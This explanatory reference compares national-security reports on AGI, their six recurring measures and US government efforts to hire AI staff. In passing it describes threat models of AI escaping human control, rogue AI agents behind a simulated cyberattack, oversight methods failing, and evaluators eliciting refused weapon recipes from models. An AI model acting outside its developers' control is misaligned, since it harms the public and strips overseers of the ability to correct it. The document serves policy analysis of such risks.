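# Recommendations that recur in national-security reports on AGI

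## The reports, the six measures and the two explanations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In the past few years, defence think tanks, policy institutes and government foresight offices have published many reports on what AGI would mean for national security. The reports differ on when AGI will arrive, who will build it and what could go wrong, but they make much the same recommendations.

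The reports differ widely on when AGI will arrive, who will build it and what dangers it poses. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, consider it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, gives no date and assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists. Pavel, Ke and colleagues, in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, lay out eight futures. The summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) describes one in which scattered development strengthens China, another in which the United States pulls ahead, and a third in which the world halts development after a large AI malfunction. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee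 to plan for five dangers: a sudden decisive weapon, a broad shift in the balance of power, amateurs who learn to make dangerous weapons, AI that acts outside human control, and a race that causes a conflict.

Two crisis games from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, show how different crises can lead to similar advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game in which US intelligence reports a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI first and asks for government support. A companion volume, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes four runs of a different game. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried it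 out. Although the first crisis is a contest between states and the second has no state behind it, players in both wanted a government able to understand advanced AI models quickly and a working arrangement with the companies that build them.

### Who writes the reports, and how

The reports are mostly by people who work just outside government and write for people inside it. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. For the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the organisers gathered about 80 people, including two members of Congress, in the US Capitol. Sometimes a government co-hosts the event. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a 2025 workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation,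 a Canadian think tank, ran with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials.

Many of these authors use a scenario set, which describes several futures and is meant to help planners prepare for all of them together, without claiming that any one will happen. A forecast, by contrast, gives an event a date or a probability and can turn out to be wrong. Cass-Beggs and da Mota invite readers to ask of each future, "What if they occurred?" They built their set from three uncertainties (how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers share the lead), and their five futures for 2030 range from a stall in progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. They think a stall is unlikely but include it to mark one end of the range. The Centre for Future Generations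 (CFG), a European think tank, started from 25 candidate parameters and placed its own five futures along two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that governments should treat forecasts the way defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. Scenario analysis has a weakness that affects everything built on it. Events can refute a forecast, but a set of scenarios goes wrong mainly by leaving out possible futures, and its authors choose which ones to leave out.

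### The six measures

A few terms come up in every report. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves.

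AGI itself is harder to define, and the choice of definition changes the advice. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines. In the game about the Chinese programme, Predd and colleagues found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how each player defined AGI.

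Six measures recur across these definitions:

- Government technical staff are public employees who can test, build or take apart AI systems themselves.
- Government compute is chips and data centres under state control, on which agencies and publicly supported researchers can run models.
- Evaluation capacity is the standing ability of a government to test frontier models, which in the United States sits largely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.
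- Pre-release access lets a government use or test a model before its developer releases it to others.
- Weight security protects model weights against theft by foreign services, criminals and insiders.
- Public funding of alignment research pays for work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

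The reports' agreements on the six measures depend partly on one another. Sarma and colleagues argue that security testing has to happen before deployment, and therefore requires trusted access to frontier systems and the technical capacity to assess them. Anyone who accepts the need for evaluation already has most of the reason to want staff and access. A tally that counts each measure separately will overstate how often the authors reached the same view independently.

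### Robust, no-regret and low-regret

Authors who recommend these measures tend to justify them with one of three words, which they use loosely. A robust measure performs acceptably across the futures considered, though perhaps best in none. All-season tyres are robust: winter tyres beat them in snow and summer tyres beat them on a hot road, but they will do in either. A no-regret measure leaves its owner no worse off than inaction in every future considered. Cancelling a subscription that nobody in the house uses is an example, since it saves money whether the family grows richer or poorer. A low-regret measure costs little in the futures where it proves unnecessary. Most smoke alarms never detect a fire, and few people resent having bought one. (Regret, in the technical sense, is how much worse a choice turns out in a given future than the best choice for that future.)

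Most of what the reports call no-regret falls short of that definition. The Federation of American Scientists use the phrase for steps that improve preparedness "without requiring confident predictions about AI timelines or outcomes". Such steps don't depend on a forecast, but they may still have drawbacks if AGI never comes. Smith and colleagues report that players in the Los Angeles game used "no-regret" for responses they would take whoever had launched the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Isolating a data centre that turns out to be clean may still be the right decision, but it hurts everyone whose work runs on it.

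The Institute for Progress (IFP) is more careful. In August 2026 it proposed 23 measures to prepare for AI that automates AI research. One of its tests was that a measure should have low costs or clear benefits even if the danger proves unlikely. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presented the list to a wider public and used the more accurate label, "low-regret". One item is a budget for CAISI of at least $84 million a year. If the danger never appears, the money will still have been spent, so the case for it has to be that the sum is small or that CAISI is useful in other ways.

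Sarma and colleagues prefer the word "robust", which they apply to government expertise and evaluation capacity. They expect both to be worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technical approach. They also set out the objection that money and attention spent on speculative futures are not available for present problems, and that an appeal to catastrophe, pushed far enough, will justify almost any precaution.

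### Two explanations for the recurrence

One explanation is that the measures are useful across many possible futures. Authors who take many futures seriously will reject whatever helps in one and does damage in another, and because they reason in similar ways, their reports will recommend similar measures. Jim Mitre gave two examples of policies with this problem in an interview that RAND published in 2025. A crash programme like the Manhattan Project makes sense for a country that wants the lead, but it may provoke China into racing. A moratorium deals with the danger of runaway AI, but it may hand the lead to China. At a minimum, Mitre said, leaders should know the state of the technology and military cyber operators should be working with the best models. Neither step commits a government to a crash programme or a moratorium.

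This robustness explanation has some substance because scenario work can lead to different recommendations for different futures. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend promoting adoption and strengthening cyber defences if AI stalls, and cooperating internationally to prevent uncontrollable superintelligence if it does not. A measure recommended across futures this different is more likely to be robust.

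The other explanation is that the recommendations reflect institutional agendas, meaning what each organisation wanted before it considered AGI. On this account, analysts already had a list of things that governments ought to do, and they treat AGI as a new reason to recommend them. They need not be acting in bad faith. People notice the problems they were trained to notice, and an expert on government capacity will find a shortage of it in most crises.

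The player lists from the Los Angeles game show how this could happen. Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 seats across the four runs, so it is not very surprising that the players asked for more analysis. But the fourth run had eleven current and former officials and no analysts, and Smith and colleagues report that players in every run wanted investment in rapid analysis and attribution of AI-enabled attacks. This weakens the suspicion but doesn't remove it, because RAND had chosen the officials partly for their interest in AI policy.

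A newer way that recommendations can carry over between reports is through drafting by language models. Large language models wrote most of the first draft of the forecasting study by Sarma and colleagues, from the researchers' outlines. The researchers checked the drafts and set the priorities among the recommendations themselves. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but they stayed alert to blind spots that the models might share. Still, a model trained on a decade of policy papers seems likely to reproduce what those papers usually recommend.

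Both explanations can be true of the same measure. A company that makes smoke alarms has an obvious reason to recommend them, and smoke alarms do work. If an institution wanted a measure before it wrote its report, that explains why the report recommends it, but judging whether the recommendation is any good requires separate evidence.

### Four observations that help to tell them apart

The most informative check is whether anyone tested the measure in futures where it could do harm. Government compute might stand idle, or a rival might mistake it for the start of a weapons programme, and a government that holds models before release gives thieves another place to steal them from. If the robustness explanation is right, the measure should survive such tests, or its advocates should at least be able to name the futures where it fails and say how badly. If the agenda explanation is right,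 we would expect that nobody ran the tests, or that the scenario set contains only futures that favour the measure.

Crisis games are poor evidence on this point because every RAND exercise in the series opens with an acute emergency, when few people wish they had prepared less. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that AI progress could stagnate for a long period but decline to develop that future in detail, even though it is the one in which their robust investments would be hardest to justify.

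Critics first point out that a measure predates concern with AGI, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because both explanations predict old measures. The robustness explanation does so because something useful in most futures was probably useful in most pasts as well. A government that buys complicated technology, for example, has always needed people who understand it. Whether the measure's design has changed is better evidence. If the agenda explanation is right, the old proposal should reappear with its design unchanged and AGI added to the preamble, whereas if the robustness explanation is right, the design should have changed with the problem. Computer security, for instance, is decades old, but IFP wants defence, intelligence and standards bodies to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and to test them in a government facility, which would have made little sense before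 the weights were worth stealing.

The robustness explanation predicts that bodies without shared funders or staff will also propose these measures, while the agenda explanation predicts that the measures will recur less often where such ties are weaker. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists' report. Smith and colleagues list donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of work on AI risk, though RAND states that its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Bodies with separate funding can still draw on the same work. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, for example, had the Canadian government as co-host but cite Mitre's work in their background reading. Shared vocabulary is even weaker evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) also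 calls for policies "robust to a wide range of possible scenarios", but that phrase could describe many incompatible policies.

Finally, a new administration with a different view of which future is coming may keep a measure or drop it. The one that took office in the United States in 2025 embraced what CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) calls a pro-innovation approach, with the private sector at the centre. If a measure is worth having under most views of the future, such a government should keep it, perhaps under another name and with another justification. If it mainly expressed what one set of institutions wanted, it should fade once their allies leave office. The evidence will be untidy, since offices can survive through inertia and good programmes can be cut in budget disputes unrelated to their merits. Staff numbers, money and assigned tasks are therefore better guides than an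 office's name.

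## Which reports recommend which measures

Whether a measure recurs depends on what counts as recommending it. Some reports recommend that a named agency build a particular facility, while others mention that governments will need more expertise. A reader looking for agreement could count both as support for the same measure.

### Six texts compared

The table below covers six texts from five institutions. Mitre's spoken testimony on the five problems and the forecasting study by Sarma and colleagues both come from RAND. The table also includes CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* and the Canadian workshop report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota. IFP sent its advice to the White House in 2025, when officials were collecting ideas for the AI Action Plan released that July. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford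 University, shortly before the change of administration.

The table uses this reference's own coding of the recommendations. A measure counts as specific if the authors say who should act and what that body should do. It counts as general if their wording could cover the measure but leaves one of those two things open. It counts as absent if it is not among the recommendations, even when the authors discuss the subject elsewhere. For example, Sarma and colleagues argue for trusted access to frontier systems, but the table marks it as absent because it is not among their eight recommendations.

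| Text | Body and date | Future or futures assumed | Staff | Compute | Evaluation | Pre-release access | Weight security | Alignment funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikow and colleagues | Hoover, December 2024 | No position on whether AGI is near | General | General | Specific | Specific | General | Absent |
| Mitre | RAND, March 2025 | Five dangers, possibly within a few years | General | General | General | Absent | Absent | Absent |
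| IFP | IFP, 2025 | Fast progress and rivalry with China | General | Specific | Specific | General | Specific | Specific |
| CNAS | CNAS, November 2025 | Fast progress, uncertain dangers | Specific | Absent | Specific | General | Absent | Absent |
| Sarma and colleagues | RAND, 2026 | A range of arrival dates | General | Absent | Specific | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | CIGI, 2026 | Five futures for 2030 | General | General | General | Absent | Absent | General |

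Of the 36 cells that code a measure, 23 show at least a general mention, which suggests broad agreement, but only nine show a specific proposal. Four of those nine concern evaluation. The other five measures have one specific proposal each, and IFP makes three of these, on compute, weight security and alignment funding.

With only six texts, the exact numbers don't matter, and another reader would code some cells differently. Zelikow and colleagues are a borderline case on compute. They explain that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, would allow the government to commandeer production from chip companies such as Nvidia. But they describe this as an existing power that might become necessary and don't ask the president to use it, so the table codes their position on compute as general.

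The reports agree on evaluation but recommend it for different purposes. Sarma and colleagues want to know how fast the technology is moving. Public benchmarks often saturate within two years (the best models all score near the top), and test questions leak into training data, so they ask government and philanthropic funders to pay for new, closely guarded tests outside the frontier laboratories. IFP would have the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, report to national security officials on unreleased American models and on foreign ones. CNAS would have CAISI coordinate all of the federal government's work on AI risks. Zelikow and colleagues make the most demanding proposal. They think evaluators will have to build models capable of terrible harm, under safeguards like those for the most dangerous pathogens, to learn what an enemy might build. An agency equipped for one of these jobs would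 not necessarily be able to do the others.

### How general wording inflates the count

Two reports make different recommendations about compute. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise governments to invest in "widespread skills and access to data and computing power." IFP recommends that the Defense Department "build and operate a pilot SL-4 AI cluster." SL-4, or Security Level 4, comes from a RAND framework for protecting model weights and means that a site can withstand routine attacks by the most capable state hackers.

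The Canadian advice and the proposal for a secure military cluster could both be loosely counted as government compute, but a government could fully carry out either one without the other. Subsidising cloud computing for small firms would satisfy the Canadian advice without giving the state any chips of its own, and a secure military cluster would not help small firms. The table counts the Canadian advice as government compute, though this is a generous reading. If only specific proposals count, the number of texts recommending government compute falls from four to one, and the number recommending government technical staff falls from six to one.

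Keywords can mislead in the same way. IFP's section on attracting AI "talent" is mostly about visas and green cards, though a quick reader might enter it under government staff. It includes a recruitment programme modelled on Project Paperclip, which brought German scientists to the United States after the Second World War. Most of the people it would attract would presumably work for companies and universities. Similarly, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to harden the digital systems that society depends on against cyberattack, but they make no recommendation about protecting model weights. This is an odd gap, because in one of their futures several rivals reach superintelligence partly by stealing weights from one another.

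The result also depends on which measures the table includes. Contingency planning is not one of the six, but five of the six texts ask for it. Mitre wants plans for a loss of control and for a Chinese technological surprise. CNAS asks for plans that would let officials act quickly, backed by regular exercises with companies. Zelikow and colleagues suggest a playbook for when AI begins to improve itself in earnest. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want coordinated emergency protocols, and even preparations for a prolonged shutdown of the internet.

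Sarma and colleagues' plans include triggers, which are observable events that would force officials to reconsider. Two examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. Even on the loose count, only staff and evaluation appear in more texts than contingency planning. Reports may recommend contingency planning partly because a plan costs far less than a data centre.

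### Starting from problems or from one expected future

Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the best one per cent of human programmers. He then described his five problems and, based on them, asked that the national security community understand the technology, experiment with military uses on sufficient compute, and plan for contingencies.

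Mitre's three recommendations don't match the five problems one by one. None is aimed specifically at amateurs who learn to make weapons, or at a race that triggers a war. They mainly address something Mitre points out is common to all five problems, that government is not the one developing this technology. The recommendations are probably so general because each has to help with five different dangers.

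*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also starts from problems, namely rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI. But it divides the work on each subject into technical tasks, which have a clear end point, and "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and tend to produce unintended consequences. For information security, the technical task is to patch known vulnerabilities in developers' computers, and the wicked problem is to guard against insiders without stopping researchers from working. For loss of control, researchers can look for ways to make today's models follow instructions, but nobody can say in advance when a changing population of AI systems will be safe. This division helps in judging all six measures, because a government can usually buy the technical part but will find the rest much harder.

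IFP and CNAS each base their recommendations on one expected course of events. IFP expects models to become valuable enough for China to steal. It argues that the market will not protect them, because American developers are racing one another and any company that spends enough to keep out China's best hackers risks falling behind. IFP therefore proposes "Special Compute Zones", in which the government would speed up permits and energy supplies for clusters of at least five gigawatts, and the companies would have to accept much stricter security in return. The argument is strong if events go as IFP expects. If progress stalled and the models were soon out of date, the security would be worth much less, though the new power stations would still be useful.

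CNAS argues that officials who wait for complete evidence will act too late, because AI is progressing quickly and safeguards take time to develop. Its November 2025 report compares GPT-4, which in 2023 could manage software tasks that take people five minutes, with GPT-5, which could manage tasks of more than two hours. CNAS adds that a serious accident could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also make the Three Mile Island comparison, citing other authors. The comparison gives people who mainly want faster development and people who mainly fear it a reason to support the same precautions.

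Planning for one future is risky because its expected date can change. Sarma and colleagues note that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, shifted his estimate in late 2025 from about 2027 to about 2030. They consider the difference to have little operational importance. But if a plan requires new power stations or several years of recruitment, three years could determine whether it is ready in time.

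Zelikow and colleagues try to avoid the problem by not assuming a particular future. They compare AGI to a summit and the ability to assess its dangers to a base camp. They argue that governments should start building that ability at once, whether or not they later decide to pursue AGI. This is a good argument for evaluation, but the work involved is large. It includes a public-private partnership on what they call a historic scale, long-term contracts with companies, and possibly government money for the companies' growth. If AGI turns out to be distant, a government will have paid for a lot of preparation far in advance.

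### Several scenarios, and what follows from each

Cass-Beggs and da Mota come closest to deriving their recommendations scenario by scenario. From the 30 possible combinations of their three uncertainties, they chose five, favouring extreme futures because planners tend to neglect them. They left out a world with AGI but no superintelligence, which they expect to be brief and unstable. Each of the five scenarios has its own list of policy responses, and workshop groups then discussed the scenarios and made further proposals.

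None of the six measures appears in the workshop's lists for all five futures in the form that most of the other texts give it. If progress stalls, the workshop recommends general versions of three of them: access to compute, strategies to retain talent, and shared frameworks for evaluation. If people can control one or more superintelligences, it recommends preventing war and keeping any single faction from taking power. Alignment research appears directly in the list for a superintelligence that nobody controls.

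Some kind of monitoring appears under all five futures, which fits the strong support for evaluation in the table, but the work involved differs. In a stall, allies compare their methods for testing commercial models. Between two powers with superintelligence, inspectors would have to verify that a rival was keeping an agreement. An agency like CAISI could reasonably prepare for the allied work, but technical skill would not be enough to get its staff into a Chinese data centre.

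Cass-Beggs and da Mota examine each future separately, then sort the responses into "no regrets" actions, which are likely to help in most or all of the futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. They say the usual procedure would be to carry out the first group and only prepare the second, but suggest that governments may need to implement both as soon as possible because the stakes are so high and AI could advance suddenly. In their view, even a five per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plans.

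That reasoning supports making plans, but it is a weaker reason to carry them all out, and it removes most of the benefit of sorting them. The bets include citizen defence brigades, stockpiles, joint international limits on automation, and the ability to prevent anyone in the world from building superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the costs of acting now "relatively modest" next to the risks, but they don't estimate those costs. A scenario exercise should help a government decide what to leave undone, and this one does little to help with that decision.

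One participant defended broad preparation by comparing it to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams and deliveries. Sarma and colleagues similarly claim that planning for the hardest scenarios often produces tools that work in easier ones. The Canadian lists only partly support this. Backup archives and better detection of new pathogens would be useful in many emergencies, but a "kill switch" for superintelligence has no obvious use if AI has stopped improving.

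CFG instead draws five takeaways from its five scenarios as a whole. One is that existing methods of oversight, such as human feedback, may fail as models become more capable. Another is that there is no business-as-usual future, since even today's AI would change work and culture if enough people adopted it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume something similar. In their scenario where AI progress stalls, adoption still grows rapidly, autonomous weapons spread, and criminals use AI for serious cyber and biological attacks.

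Neither set includes a future in which AI turns out to matter little. There are reasons for leaving it out, and recent progress makes it look less likely than it once did. But without it, neither set tests the six measures against the future that would challenge them most, and nor does the study by Sarma and colleagues.

### What divides the authors

The reports differ much more on four bolder proposals: a state-led project to build AGI, a moratorium, sabotage of rivals' projects, and licences for developers. The six measures mostly help a government understand AI and keep its options open. People with different fears find it harder to agree on the four proposals, which would decide who may build AI.

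#### A state-led project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes the proposal and warns that a centralised project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. Zelikow and colleagues think it is too early to decide whether governments should own or sponsor the pursuit of AGI. They don't expect any public institution in the free world to match AI companies' money, staff and knowledge in the foreseeable future, and they advise against relying too much on nationalisation.

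For a scenario with several superintelligences, Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose bringing AI companies under democratic state control before the companies build superintelligence. State control protects citizens from an overly powerful company, but it may frighten other countries. In one version of the scenario, the American and Chinese governments have already taken control of their companies, and the risk of catastrophic war is much greater as a result.

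Authors also disagree about whether racing is dangerous. Sarah Kreps's paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned jointly by Perry World House and RAND, is about how accelerating AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable. Mitre, by contrast, lists the race among his five problems because it could trigger a conflict.

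#### A moratorium

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's Canadian proposal would prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. IFP wants the United States to build enormous data centres faster, and CNAS opens by quoting Vice President JD Vance's warning that too much restriction would paralyse a promising technology. One government probably could not follow all of this advice. According to geopolitic.ro's summary, Pavel and colleagues imagine a halt only after a malfunction. The Canadian proposal asks governments to halt development before one occurs, when the evidence is weaker and companies still have strong reasons to continue.

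#### Sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest protocols for "scaled and predictable" sabotage and retaliation, to keep an attack on a data centre from turning into a general war. One participant at their workshop objected that mutual assured destruction without the talks that create assurance is "just mutual destruction". Participants also feared that a country about to fall hopelessly behind would strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

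Sabotage also conflicts with two of the six measures. Deterrence of this kind requires that rivals can sabotage each other's data centres, whereas IFP wants American ones to withstand both theft and sabotage. If a country secured its compute and weights perfectly, its rivals could no longer count on stopping it. *Superintelligence Strategy* also includes information security among the problems to solve, so its advocates need defences that keep out criminals but still leave other states a way to interfere, which would be difficult to design.

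#### Licensing

Participants who discussed advanced AI short of AGI recommended licensing regimes for development and deployment. Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves propose requiring developers to get authorisation before building anything above a capability threshold. Zelikow and colleagues prefer to begin with voluntary guidance. Companies that follow it would gain some protection from lawsuits, and the guidance could become technical standards as the science improves. They also want to keep the people who assess threats separate from the regulators. CNAS recommends that officials plan compulsory information-sharing and testing, to use if the voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. IFP relies mostly on incentives, such as faster permits for companies that accept security conditions.

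This disagreement affects pre-release access more than any of the other five measures. Zelikow and colleagues want governments to evaluate models independently before release, with a presumption against releasing models with downloadable weights until they have been evaluated. But at the end of 2024 they could identify only about three cases in which companies had let outsiders test a frontier model before deployment. A government that depends on a company's permission can lose access just when a model is most worrying, or most valuable to the company. Proposals for early access therefore need to specify what should happen when a company refuses, and they differ on this.

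## Technical staff in government

Early access to a model does a government little good if nobody on its staff can test it. In RAND's game about the Chinese programme, the players have to decide whether to believe the American company's claim to have built AGI. They could ask the company, which wants federal money, or its competitors, which would prefer that it not get any. If the government employs someone who can examine the model, they can ask that person instead. The reports recommend that the same staff run tests, check that contracts for AI services meet the government's needs, and advise officials in a crisis.

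Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2025 that the government already has experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons who can help test models. CNAS agrees but argues that agencies also need people who know AI itself. A chemist can tell whether a model's recipe for a nerve agent would work. But testers need AI expertise to get the recipe out of a model that its developer has trained to refuse, and to judge whether a failed attempt means that the model lacks the information or that the tester wrote a poor prompt.

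The other five measures all need technical staff. Government data centres need engineers to run them, evaluations need testers, rules for protecting model weights need inspectors who can spot a weak defence, and research funders need reviewers who can recognise a good proposal. Early access needs testers too, and it has a time limit. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners received it. An agency that starts looking for testers when the model arrives will run out of time long before it finds any.

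The order also gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. It gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, the same 60 days to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists. Few of those recruits could have arrived in time to help design the tests.

### Recruitment, step by step

Pay is the first obstacle. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose budget request for fiscal year 2025 put the best-paid job in AI evaluation at $164,000 a year. CNAS found that in November 2025 OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 a year, plus shares, for a job on its own evaluation team. CNAS points out that testing a frontier model takes the same skills as training one, so an evaluator can leave government for a company without retraining.

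Higher salaries would not help much without a larger budget. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That would pay about 60 people at $164,000 each, or 27 at $370,000, with nothing left for computing. Kratsios told a House hearing in July 2026 that evaluators are harder to recruit than other officials because they can easily earn more elsewhere.

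After pay, the next problem is how long hiring takes. The best recent evidence on this is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, into agencies for two years. OPM screens the applicants once and sends agencies a shared list, so each agency doesn't have to advertise and screen for itself. FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reported that OPM had sent out just over 700 names by mid-April, including 353 software engineers and 201 data scientists on the first two lists.

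Screening went fairly quickly, but the later steps did not. By May, agencies had hired about 200 people, but only about 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. The director, Kevin Hennecken, expected more than 100 to have started by June, but only about 60 had. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) puts the figure at about 500 in mid-November, half the original goal after eleven months. OPM still expects to reach 1,000.

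Officials give different reasons for the delay. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that onboarding takes a long time even when candidates are available. Pete Waterman, who runs the federal scheme for approving cloud services, blamed veterans' preference, the rule that gives veterans priority in federal hiring. FedScoop reports that his agency temporarily placed him on leave after he posted the complaint on LinkedIn.

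Much of the work the reports describe is secret, so many recruits will also need a security clearance. An AI specialist without one can't work on the classified tests that Executive Order 14409 requires. Citizenship can be another barrier. War Force, a branch of Tech Force that recruits software engineers for the defence department, accepts only US citizens (Jamison 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). IFP hopes to attract the best foreign AI researchers to the United States, but most who came couldn't take such a post for years.

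The government also has to place recruits where their skills matter. OPM circulates lists of candidates and agencies choose from them, so people tend to go wherever a manager has vacancies and moves fast. In April the Treasury's chief information officer said he had already recruited over 100 people from Tech Force. His counterpart at the Department of Housing and Urban Development would have liked 50 to 100, mainly to modernise the department's computer systems. That work is useful but has little to do with judging whether a company has built AGI. The total of 500 is therefore a poor measure of how many people in government can test a frontier model.

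Retaining staff is hardly a goal of Tech Force. Recruits may try to stay after two years, but the programme's partner companies have agreed to create paths for them into the private sector. An engineer who started in the summer of 2026 is due to leave in the summer of 2028, well before 2030, when Cass-Beggs and da Mota's five futures are set.

### What each route fixes and what it leaves

Special hiring authority lets an agency skip parts of the normal competition, pay above the normal scale, or both. It suits a small team that needs a few experienced people, and it is the most direct way to narrow the pay gap. But it doesn't speed up background checks, and federal pay doesn't include company shares, which may double in value.

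Fixed-term fellowships bring in junior staff, who may not be in short supply. The Pentagon closed applications for a cyber apprenticeship early after more than 15,000 people had applied (Graham 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). The US Digital Corps, a federal fellowship for early-career technologists, graduated its largest class in July 2026. At the ceremony, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that the government "has starved for talent" (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Private donors also pay for policy fellowships, and earlier proposals for a digital service academy would have trained more beginners. None of these routes supplies many people who have trained or tested a frontier model.

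According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*, OPM's planning guidance for fiscal 2027 requires agencies to write hiring plans for AI and other technical posts. It also tells them to aim for at least 33 per cent early-career workers among external hires and to fill at least 60 per cent of external competitive posts from shared lists. Shared lists work well when many agencies want roughly the same kind of engineer, but they are less suited to finding the few dozen people who know how to test whether a model can design a pathogen.

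Secondment from companies brings in experienced people. Tech Force borrows managers from its partners, who take unpaid leave and keep shares they have earned but that have not yet vested. The Justice Department's lawyers approved the arrangement. It reduces the financial sacrifice more than any public salary could, though the numbers are small. FedScoop reported that Hennecken had a little over 15 people in the pipeline in May. But secondees who keep shares have a financial reason to want their company to do well.

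A reserve corps would let specialists keep their private jobs, train with the government for a few weeks a year and report for duty in an emergency. It would cost little in quiet years and bring in people with up-to-date skills. But an AI emergency may also hit the reservists' employers. If a model has escaped its developer's control, for example, the government and the developer will both want the same engineers at once.

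CNAS also suggests using federally funded research and development centres, independent bodies that do long-term work for the government and may see sensitive data that ordinary contractors can't. There were 44 of them as of November 2025. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, already works on cybersecurity with the MITRE Corporation, an operator of such centres. These centres can hire specialists more easily than agencies can, but CNAS wants them to add to the government's own staff rather than replace them, because officials must limit what outsiders do with classified material.

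Tech Force combines several of these routes. MeriTalk's *OPM Opens Applications for New Cybersecurity Role* reported that OPM added a cybersecurity role in April 2026, drawing partly on a federal scholarship scheme. Executive Order 14409 expands this hiring. The specialists should help with the order's defensive tasks, such as finding and patching weaknesses in federal networks. Measuring what a new model could do to those networks is a related skill, but an agency would be unwise to assume that the same people can do both.

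### Losses, gains and the British comparison

The United States had been recruiting AI specialists before Tech Force. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI started a government-wide hiring drive, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. His administration then closed 18F, a team of technologists that built software for other agencies, and turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. Between Trump's inauguration and May 2026, the government lost more than 16,500 people in IT jobs, FedScoop found in OPM data.

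By November, Tech Force had replaced about one in 33 of those departures. The comparison is rough, since most of those who left were presumably not AI specialists and some of the jobs may not have needed filling. But a government that wants technical staff for an uncertain future would normally start by keeping the ones it has. The losses also affect recruitment, because candidates choosing between a federal job and one at a laboratory can no longer count on the federal job being more secure.

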